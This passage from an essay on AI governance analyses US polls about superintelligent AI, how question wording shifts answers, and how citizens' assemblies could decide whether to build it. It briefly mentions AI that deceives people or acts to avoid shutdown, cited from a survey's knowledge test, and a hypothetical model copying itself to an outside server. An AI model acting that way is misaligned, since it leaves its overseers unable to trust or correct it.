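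A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed this and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over the AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they don't show that opposition fell from 64%. Because Bryson Gillette asked about companies, someone who would trust a public laboratory, like the one Lazar and Pascal propose, could still be counted as opposed.

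The third survey was about the pace of AI in general. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, run it together and funded an earlier edition (AP-NORC, 2025). NORC questioned 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

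Three separate results are 64%, which makes them easy to confuse. The third is the share of people in the 2025 survey who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want an artelect eventually.

The surveys also differ in how they recruited people. NORC's panel is probability-based, meaning NORC selects members at random instead of letting them sign up. This usually gives a better picture of the public. The published margins of error are only a partial guide to accuracy. The usual margin for a simple random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 2.2 points for 2,000 people. Bryson Gillette reports this margin for 2025, although it also weighted its sample to match the population, which normally makes the margin larger.

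### Refusing, delaying and regulating

The 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were divided about the future. About 30% of all respondents thought it should never be developed, and the other 34% or so would allow it once it was shown to be safe. The two groups agree about what to do now but would disagree if safety research succeeded.

The Future of Life Institute quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to be counting everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including the undecided and roughly 11% who were content for development to proceed through normal business processes. The institute also describes the 5% who did choose "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo, but "normal business processes" sounds at least as much like the status quo.

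Respondents also rated several policies one at a time, so they could support ones that conflict. 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some of them must have supported both.

A similar problem affects a poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress found 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters in favour and 25% against.

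That is more than twice the 30% who answered "never" in 2025. The bill combines two policies and voters could give only one answer, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than a hardening of opinion since then. Someone who wanted a pause but disliked a permanent ban might well have said yes to the bill. In the 2025 survey, that person could choose to wait.

Polls also disagree about whether Americans want AI to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that they wanted to slow it down but not stop it. In November, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) described a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans in which 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The imaginary button would work in every country at once without inspectors, so pushing it is easier than supporting a real ban. Only 45% in the same poll wanted no superintelligent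 AI agents to exist. At least 13% would therefore push the button without ruling out such agents, although stopping AI now would presumably prevent them.

### The same ban in two questions

The clearest example of how wording affects answers comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full text of each question. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Two questions paired almost exactly the same ban with different alternatives. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved it would be safe.

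| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for illegal activity | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory safety measures, including guardrails against extreme risks | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In one question 63% chose a ban, and in another 21% did, so a campaigner and an AI company could each truthfully report the figure that suited them. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated. A similar pair of questions about data centres supports this interpretation. The share who favoured banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI guardrails.

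The reading is reasonable, but the second question describes guardrails as preventing AI from escaping human control, which makes them sound better than they may be. If developers could guarantee that, hardly anyone would need a ban. But nobody knows how to guarantee it for an artelect, and the question leaves this out.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this and preferred guardrails to a ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the ban would cover every system more powerful than today's, including many that are less capable than humans. The 82% is more relevant to a decision about artelects than the 21%, but it is weaker evidence of what people think, because the statement sounded reasonable, mentioned no drawbacks and offered no alternative.

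These figures have a margin of error of 4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 540 people would give. The sample came from online panels that people volunteer to join, and the margin doesn't cover any bias this causes. But neither sampling error nor such bias could explain a gap of 42 points between two answers from the same people.

### Mentioning the costs

Polls usually find less support for caution when the question mentions a downside. According to Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The questions were about different policies, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole gap.

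The order of questions can also lead people towards an answer. The questionnaire for that poll, the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), puts the question about proving safety just after one about whether AI could be used dangerously, which gives nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about weapons when they decided whether companies should prove their products safe.

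Pollsters also mention the risk of falling behind China. In a December 2025 poll for Fox News, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation was for 33%, and 23% weren't sure. Among those who chose, about 57% took the cautious side, compared with eight in ten in the Fox poll.

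Some forced-choice questions offer such uneven options that the answers mean little. Gizmodo describes a Blue Rose question in which people chose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies. A person could choose help for workers and still want an artelect built as soon as possible.

### How firm these opinions are

Many people have never thought about superintelligence before a pollster brings it up, and some will give an answer just to be helpful. Pollsters can check for this by letting people say they aren't sure. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16% said they weren't sure.

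| Pace of AI | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | – | 16% |

Almost the same share said "too fast" in both polls, which suggests that this majority doesn't depend on people guessing. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison isn't perfect, but YouGov (2026) also found 71% saying "too fast" in May.

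Opinions about superintelligence itself are probably less settled. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and divided them into three groups by score. In the highest-scoring group, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% in the lowest. This may mean that learning about AI makes people more cautious, but the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard worrying news about AI would tend to score higher. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were more favourable to development, though many of them may have worked in technology or overrated what they knew.

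People can also feel strongly about something they know little about. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that multiple-choice answers can miss how intensely many Americans hate AI. When it offered four descriptions of AI's effect on society, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Someone with a few doubts and someone who lies awake worrying could both have chosen "concerning".

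### Whom people want in charge

Survey results differ on who should make the decisions. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, international scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. In the Fox News poll, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

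The industry came first in that poll only because supporters of government oversight split their votes among three options, which together received 61%. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards led by government and standards led by companies, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll in which voters from both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. That supports a public decision, but billionaires are an easy option to reject. The result doesn't show whether people would rather decide for themselves or leave the matter to scientists.

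### How much the issue weighs at elections

In the poll that Gold describes, 1,502 registered voters were also asked which issues they cared about, and AI came last of 13. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Bores had reason to hope that voters cared about AI, which makes the result more believable.

A large majority can have little effect on an election. If 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast but nearly all of them vote on prices or health care, a candidate loses little by ignoring their views on AI. Voters who do care about AI may also have no candidate they trust on it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% think neither party would do a good job.

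This could change. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion could move quickly. But if people began to care only after an artelect caused a disaster, they might no longer be able to do anything about it.

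### What surveys can and can't establish

The surveys are good evidence that the American public has not endorsed a race to build artelects. Different pollsters found that large majorities, among both Republicans and Democrats, think AI is moving too fast or first want proof that it can be controlled. The surveys also give some support to Lovely's guess that no public would vote for this technology, at least if the vote were held now and people could choose to wait for proof of safety.

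Repeating the same question is the best way to see whether opinion is changing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Older surveys are harder to compare because "AI" meant much weaker systems then. AI Impacts cites one from 2018 in which 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

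There is less evidence on what people would want from an artelect. Bostrom's case for building one depends on people wanting much longer lives. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Only 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it a bad one. Some people may want cures without wanting to live for centuries, though the two questions were also about different kinds of AI.

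Teslo argues that Americans reject even the futures that AI companies would consider a success. In the Blue Rose poll, 65% rejected a world without work and 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. These results are a serious reason to doubt that people want such a future. But Amodei also opposes handing government over to AI, so someone could reject a world run by superintelligence and still want an artelect that cures cancer under human control.

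All of these polls surveyed only Americans, so they can't show what people want in China and India, where more than a third of humanity lives. They also reveal very little about whether the "solid majority of the world's population" that Häggström asks for would agree to building an artelect.

Respondents have also seldom heard the best case on either side. The 2025 description of superhuman AI gave each side's view in half a sentence. It left out the people who would die during a delay, the possibility that a dangerous system might pass its safety tests, the probability of disaster, and how long a delay might last. A person could reasonably answer "wait until it is safe" and then change their mind on learning that this might take 50 years, or that a rival would not wait.

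A poll can't replace a public decision. The Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a prohibition. Surveys are fairly good evidence that this support is missing today, but they would be much weaker evidence that it had arrived, because a company could get a majority by asking about curing diseases and leaving out the risk. A fairer test would give people the arguments and time to question experts before they answered, since some people change their views after deliberation.

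## How to hold a public deliberation on the decision

A citizens' assembly gives people chosen by lot the evidence and time to think a question through, whereas surveys mostly record what people think before anyone has explained the question to them. An assembly typically has 100 to 150 members who meet over several weekends. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar events around the world.

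A similar method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative group, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and then ask the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reviews the results and reports that average opinions often shift substantially and that participants learn measurably. Partisans can also move closer together on complicated policies, at least where the issue isn't mainly a symbol of identity. This is a reason to deliberate about artelects early, before views on them become part of people's identity as Democrats or Republicans.

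Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in a deliberative poll choose from a list of options somebody else has written. Members of an assembly can write their own. It would make sense to use both formats for artelects. An assembly of about 150 people could work out the options and the reasons for each, and a deliberative poll of 1,000 or more could then measure how many informed people prefer each option.

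### Which parts of the decision suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August 2026, distinguishes several jobs that people often treat as one. An assembly is well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because neither requires technical training.

An assembly can also review whether companies and officials behaved properly. For artelects, this review has to cover the steps before a launch, such as a decision to let automated researchers run another round of development, because nobody could hold a review after a launch that killed everyone.

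An assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. If a model copies itself to an outside server, specialists have to find out why within hours, and some of what they learn could help other people cause the same kind of incident. But an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do in such an emergency. For example, it could let them shut down a data centre for a week without a court order and require them to publish their reasons afterwards.

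Specialists should also estimate the probability of catastrophe, but an assembly could decide in advance how to combine their estimates when they disagree.

### Convening it and wording the question

The convener should be able to act on the result and should have no stake in a particular answer. Few bodies meet both conditions. An AI company has a stake in the answer, and a university usually can't act on the result. Within one country, the best available compromise is probably a parliament that lets an independent board run the assembly. If the convener can change the question, replace the experts or hold back the report after seeing how members are leaning, the assembly isn't independent in practice.

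The wording of an assembly's task can settle much of the decision before anyone meets. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate (2019–2020) had to propose ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Its members were deciding how to reach a target that the government had already accepted. That was reasonable for a climate target, but an assembly asked to recommend ways of developing superintelligence safely would miss the main question, which is whether to develop it at all.

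A better question might be "Should anyone build artificial intellects far more capable than humans and, if so, when and under what conditions?" Members would start with the four courses of action (never, only once stated conditions hold, at an agreed pace, or as soon as possible) and could amend them or add others. Organisers could test the wording on a committed Terran and Cosmist. If either has no answer they would willingly give, the question needs rewriting.

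### The lottery and the people who refuse

Organisers usually run the lottery in two stages. They invite many people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, adjusting the draw so the group matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, Tang said on another occasion, and the organisers chose 447 of them.

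The size of the group limits how closely it can mirror the public. By the usual formula for a survey's margin of error, a simple random sample from an evenly split population has these margins:

| Members | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 150 | 8.0 points |
| 447 | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Halving a random group's margin of error requires four times as many people. Suppose 55% of the public opposes building artelects and 45% supports it. A random group of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing more supporters than opponents. For a group of 1,000, the chance is less than 0.1%.

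Refusals can do more damage than a small sample, and a bigger group doesn't repair it. Let p be the share of the public that supports artelects, a the rate at which supporters accept the invitation and b the rate at which opponents accept. The share of supporters among the volunteers is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the public is evenly split on building artelects, and 6% of supporters but 4% of opponents accept an invitation to join an assembly. Out of 10,000 people invited, 300 supporters and 200 opponents volunteer, so 60% of the volunteers are supporters. An assembly of 100 drawn from them will be about 60% in favour, give or take 10 points. Inviting many more people and seating 1,000 of the volunteers would narrow the margin to 3 points, but the assembly would still overstate public support by about 10 points.

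A low response rate makes this sort of bias likely. If 4,000 people volunteered in Taiwan, that was 2% of the numbers texted. Matching the group on age and region helps only if volunteers think like other people of the same age and region, but people willing to spend several weekends discussing superintelligence may think differently from those who ignore the invitation.

Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members, providing childcare and interpreters, and visiting people who don't reply. They can also ask volunteers what they think of artelects and choose a group whose range of views matches the public's. Britain's 2020 climate assembly selected members this way, based on their concern about climate change. The method requires a good survey of the whole public, and some volunteers might misstate their views to improve their chances. Readers should be suspicious of a final report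 that gives the members' ages and sexes but not how many people refused to take part or what the members thought at the start.

### Evidence and discussion

Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over participants who start out knowing little. To limit that influence, organisers can have supporters of each option write their own case, let opponents mark the claims they dispute, and print the cases with the objections. The briefing should also include the views of people who think artelects are still far off. If one camp publicly disowns the briefing, the organisers should fix the problem before the first session.

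Members should also have some control over what they hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes Stanford's online platform, where participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small random groups, and then draft, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts. An artelect assembly could go further and let members call their own witnesses. Members should also know when a company declines to hand over evidence.

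Participants will need a lot of time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the local government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 residents each spent at least 25 hours on it, and they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Whether to build an artelect is a much harder subject. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a council of 100 people who would have a three-month briefing, then serve for two years and choose between "constitutions" for AI models. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material. A longer briefing produces better-informed members, but fewer people can leave their jobs for it, and those who can may come to think like the experts who teach them.

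The small groups also need rules. In Taiwan, members sat at virtual tables of ten, and Tang says a table could pass on an idea only if everyone there could live with it. As a result, no table passed on the most drastic proposals. That worked for scam advertisements, but it would distort a discussion of artelects. Suppose 70% of the public wants a permanent ban and 30% could not live with one. The probability that a random table of ten includes nobody from that 30% is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, so only about one of 44 tables would put the ban forward. A proposal to build as soon as possible would fare no better. Because the rule favours middle positions, it is useful for working out the details of a policy but shouldn't be used to choose which options reach the final vote.

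Organisers can check the discussion by comparing the tables. If opinions moved sharply at only one table, a forceful member or a bad moderator is a likely cause. Organisers can also put the same questions to a control group that doesn't deliberate, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. If members changed their minds but did no better on factual questions, they may have followed the most confident speaker.

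### The report, the vote and the reply

Members should write the recommendations themselves, with staff helping only with clarity and legal questions. If the final text contains phrases from the briefing that no member remembers discussing, someone else probably wrote it.

A secret ballot protects members from pressure by others at their table, their employer or their government. Members should be able to rank all the options, and the report should give the full count and the minority's reasons. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* emphasizes finding common ground, which makes sense for groups this small. With 150 members and a margin of error of 8 points, a vote of 80 to 70 is weak evidence of what the whole public would choose after the same process. A majority of about 58% or more is much better evidence, provided the group hasn't been skewed by people declining to take part.

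Someone must then have a duty to respond to the proposals. The French convention shows what happens when that duty is vague. Its 150 members met over seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10.

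European institutions ran the Conference on the Future of Europe, which ended in 2022 and included four panels of 200 citizens each. The panels are good evidence that people from many countries can deliberate through interpreters. They are weaker evidence that citizens can influence the outcome, because a final body that also included politicians turned the panels' work into the conference's proposals.

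The 2021 Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world. They spent 68 hours discussing the climate crisis online and presented a declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. They had plenty of freedom, but no government had promised to act on the declaration.

For artelects, a law should name the body that must reply to the members' recommendations, set a deadline, and require reasons for each recommendation it rejects. The members should then meet again to judge the reply. Companies should not be allowed to launch an artelect in the meantime, because the reply would then come too late to affect the launch.

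### Whether deliberation would change the answer

The nearest precedent is a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea. The government stopped work on two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and let 471 citizens recommend whether to finish them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports the results at three stages. Before receiving any information, 57.0% of those who chose a side wanted construction to resume. That share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

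The balance between the sides hardly moved, but the undecided share of the panel fell from about 36% to 3% during the deliberation. A small majority of the panel also wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in future, which a yes-or-no vote on the reactors would not have shown. The government accepted the result and finished the reactors, even though the president had campaigned against them.

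This is encouraging because it shows that a government can let ordinary people make a real choice about a dangerous technology and then follow their decision. But we can't infer from it how a panel would vote on artelects, because South Koreans had lived with reactors for decades and the engineers could point to a safety record.

Deliberations about AI have so far dealt with smaller questions:

- A forum on generative AI that Meta held with Stanford surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they discussed the future of chatbots, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.
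- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organisers compared them with control groups.
- A month later, 503 people in India and the United States considered how they wanted to use AI agents, as Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes.

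None of these exercises asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, and it seems no other deliberation has either. So nobody knows whether the American majority in favor of waiting would grow or shrink after several weekends of hearing evidence.

### Plans for a global assembly

A national assembly can't speak for the billions of people elsewhere whom a launch would put at risk. In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress, Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. They argue that rival companies and governments could slow down together if each trusted the others to do the same. That trust requires inspection and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators could inspect, but evaluators whom the companies engage, using limits the companies set, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want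 the witness to be a representative assembly that neither the companies nor national governments control. They think the assurance it gives could slow the race without a world authority that has powers of coercion.

The assembly's composition would be contentious. If 100 seats were divided by population, each member would represent about 82 million people. India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States 4, and fewer than 20 countries are large enough to be sure of one. This is fair to individuals, but the two governments that matter most for AI might object, the United States because it would have so few seats and China because it couldn't choose who fills its seats. Extra seats for small countries would make the assembly less representative of humanity. Expanding it to 1,000 members would be better, since it would then include people from far more places.

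The assembly's independence would also be hard to maintain. A secret ballot would help protect members whose governments might punish them for their votes, but it wouldn't stop a government from refusing to let recruiters in. The assembly would also need its own access to the evaluators' findings, because members can't vouch for claims they have to take on a company's word.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a three-tier plan. First, within months, AI models would ask very large numbers of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it, and would draft a global constitution from the answers. Next, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the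 draft. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly.

The plan would produce something quickly, but its first tier depends on the companies that the September proposal wants to keep at a distance. Landemore points out that Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But those interviews could not include people who avoid chatbots, perhaps because they dislike AI. As with refusals, interviewing more users would not correct this.

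Landemore admits that such a constitution would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and improved later. However, later generations could amend those constitutions, whereas they could not undo the launch of an artelect. Landemore also expects the constitution to gain force over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. That would be too slow to affect the most important decision if automated AI researchers arrive in 2027.

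Other designs are more modest. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, published an options paper in 2024 with five models:

- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly;
- a series of local dialogues around the world;
- a large online process that uses technology to combine people's contributions;
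- adding AI to the agenda of deliberations on other subjects.

An independent assembly has the most freedom to ask whether to build artelects at all. Governments would be more likely to listen to a review attached to a summit, but the review would inherit the summit's agenda. Reema Patel and Rich Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, which would deal with climate first.

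Connected by Data is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was still working with volunteers to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Dozens of organisations support the campaign, but it is at an early stage. Local groups that discuss AI in their own lives may also never get to the question of artelects.

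### AI as moderator, summariser and stand-in

Assemblies are slow and expensive, so many people want AI to help run them. The case is strongest for modest jobs. Stanford's automated moderator queues speakers and gives each up to 45 seconds. Tang compares the system in Taiwan to a "chess clock with manners" that shows transcripts, prompts quiet people and limits interruptions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants rated discussions on the Stanford platform about as highly with an AI moderator as with a human one, but describes the research so far as limited. A person can say only about 110 words in 45 seconds, which may be too few to explain why they would or wouldn't risk their children's lives.

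AI can also question people before they meet. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of people who reflected with an AI changed their score on a seven-point scale, compared with 17.4% of the control group. By the end of the process, overall opinion had changed about equally in both groups, so there was no sign that the AI had steered people in one direction. An assembly on artelects would be a harder test, because the company that made the model might have billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

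Summaries are riskier because they can omit the views that matter most. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and covered a narrower range of moral views. Revel and Pénigaud think AI summaries can help people discover what they have in common, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. Members should at least approve any summary of what they said, and outsiders should be able to compare it with the transcripts.

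Another idea is to give each person an AI agent that argues for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for imaginary people divided a budget between AI safety priorities. Agents had more influence over the result when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later also helped, and agents that ran on Claude did better than those on other models. A vote on artelects would be hard to defend if the result depended partly on whose agent was pushier.

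The same researchers then had 746 real people try three methods. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Having an agent speak for them came second, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone came last. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the worst method and the best. But even the people who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a discussion among humans. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input instead of replacing it. They also suggest that agents could discuss information that companies can't share with the public. This might help with secret safety evidence, although people would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

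Replacing all the participants with AI agents works badly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested this on the Shin-Kori question, using four sets of agents built from the records of real survey respondents. Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 28.7% to 69.5% across the four sets, compared with 57.0% in the real panel. After three rounds of debate in groups of six, it ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, and all four sets had a majority for halting construction. The real panel's final support was 59.2%, so a government that relied on any of the simulated debates would have made the opposite decision.

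If the public has a right to decide about artelects, even a simulation that correctly predicts its decision doesn't satisfy that right. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation.

### Capture and the case for lasting publics

Companies have paid for or helped to organise many of the deliberations on AI. The 2025 forum on agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash, and asked where users see the most value in agents. In a statement published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, a Meta vice-president said such forums help companies develop products that respond to public opinion. This is closer to what Lovely calls market research than to public control, since no company risks hearing that it should stop, though the aim is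 sensible for a product and Stanford's methods are serious.

Random selection helps protect the members from capture because nobody can know in advance whom to bribe. It does less to protect the people around them, so the budget, the briefing and the list of experts are easier targets. Paying public money in advance, giving Terrans and Cosmists equal numbers on the board, and publishing every document would make capture harder but not impossible.

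The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a deeper criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*. They argue that democracy depends more on lasting publics than on small assemblies. They call such assemblies "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing the computing term for a copy that leaves out some of the original. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell traces the appeal of assemblies to the old idea that people are best represented by others who resemble them. He suspects that engineers especially like this idea.

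The criticism has force for artelects. An assembly disbands when it finishes, while the companies keep working. A union, a church or a political party can strike, boycott a product or vote out a government that ignores it, but an assembly's 150 members can't. Resembling the public is also a weak basis for authority. A retired nurse in Leeds may be the same age as an assembly member and live in the same region, but she never chose that member and can't remove them.

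The best reply is to connect the assembly to those larger publics. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parties and campaign groups then argued about it for months, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban. The vote gave authority to a proposal that the assembly had already examined carefully. An assembly on artelects could likewise settle the wording, the options and the evidence for a referendum. Unions, churches and campaign groups would then have a definite proposal to support or oppose, and they would still be there afterwards to notice if a government ignored the result.

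## How to make the decision binding when rivals may build anyway

A public could decide against artelects and still get one if someone else built it. De Garis thought that curiosity, economic momentum and the rivalry between the American and Chinese militaries made this inevitable.

### Whether artelects are inevitable

The argument from curiosity is the weakest of these. De Garis writes that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it", but people can choose differently. Doctors are curious about many experiments on human beings that they never carry out. De Garis's own forecast also includes a period when the Terrans could still stop the project by force.

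The economic argument is better. Karpf agrees that technologies tend to develop in profitable directions, but denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though a large industry made them. The manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and AI companies could likewise keep selling the AI that people already use, since a ban on artelects needn't cover it.

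Human cloning is the usual example of a technology that people could probably develop and mostly haven't. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, yet nobody has shown that they have cloned a human baby. Dozens of countries ban it. The United States has no federal ban, so disapproval and the high rate of failed pregnancies seem to be much of what prevents it there. But cloning people offers little money or military advantage, and one secret clone would not endanger everyone else. Gene editing shows how easily one person can break such a norm. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison, but with artelects, punishment after the first breach might come too late to prevent the harm.

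Weapons are a harder test because states want them. Most countries have joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. Nuclear restraint has worked better. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, which is hard to make. However, restraint only slowed the spread of a weapon that already existed, and a single artelect might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

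These cases show that artelects aren't inevitable, but suggest that disapproval alone won't stop them. Restraint seems to last when few people want the thing badly, or when making it requires something that inspectors can find. Many people badly want artelects, so a ban would depend largely on inspection.

### "If we don't, others will"

Many people who think artelects are dangerous help develop them anyway, arguing that someone else will if they don't. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has given this reason for taking part in the race. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules.

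The argument has some merit. Suppose a careful company's artelect would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a reckless rival's would carry 30%. If the rival is certain to launch unless the careful company launches first, launching first reduces the risk from 30% to 10%. But if the rival would launch only with probability q, holding back carries a risk of 0.3q, so launching first is safer only if q is above one third. If competition also makes the careful company cut corners, raising its own risk to 20%, q has to be above two thirds.

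The company is also a poor judge of q. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who race because they believe China is racing could provoke China into doing so.

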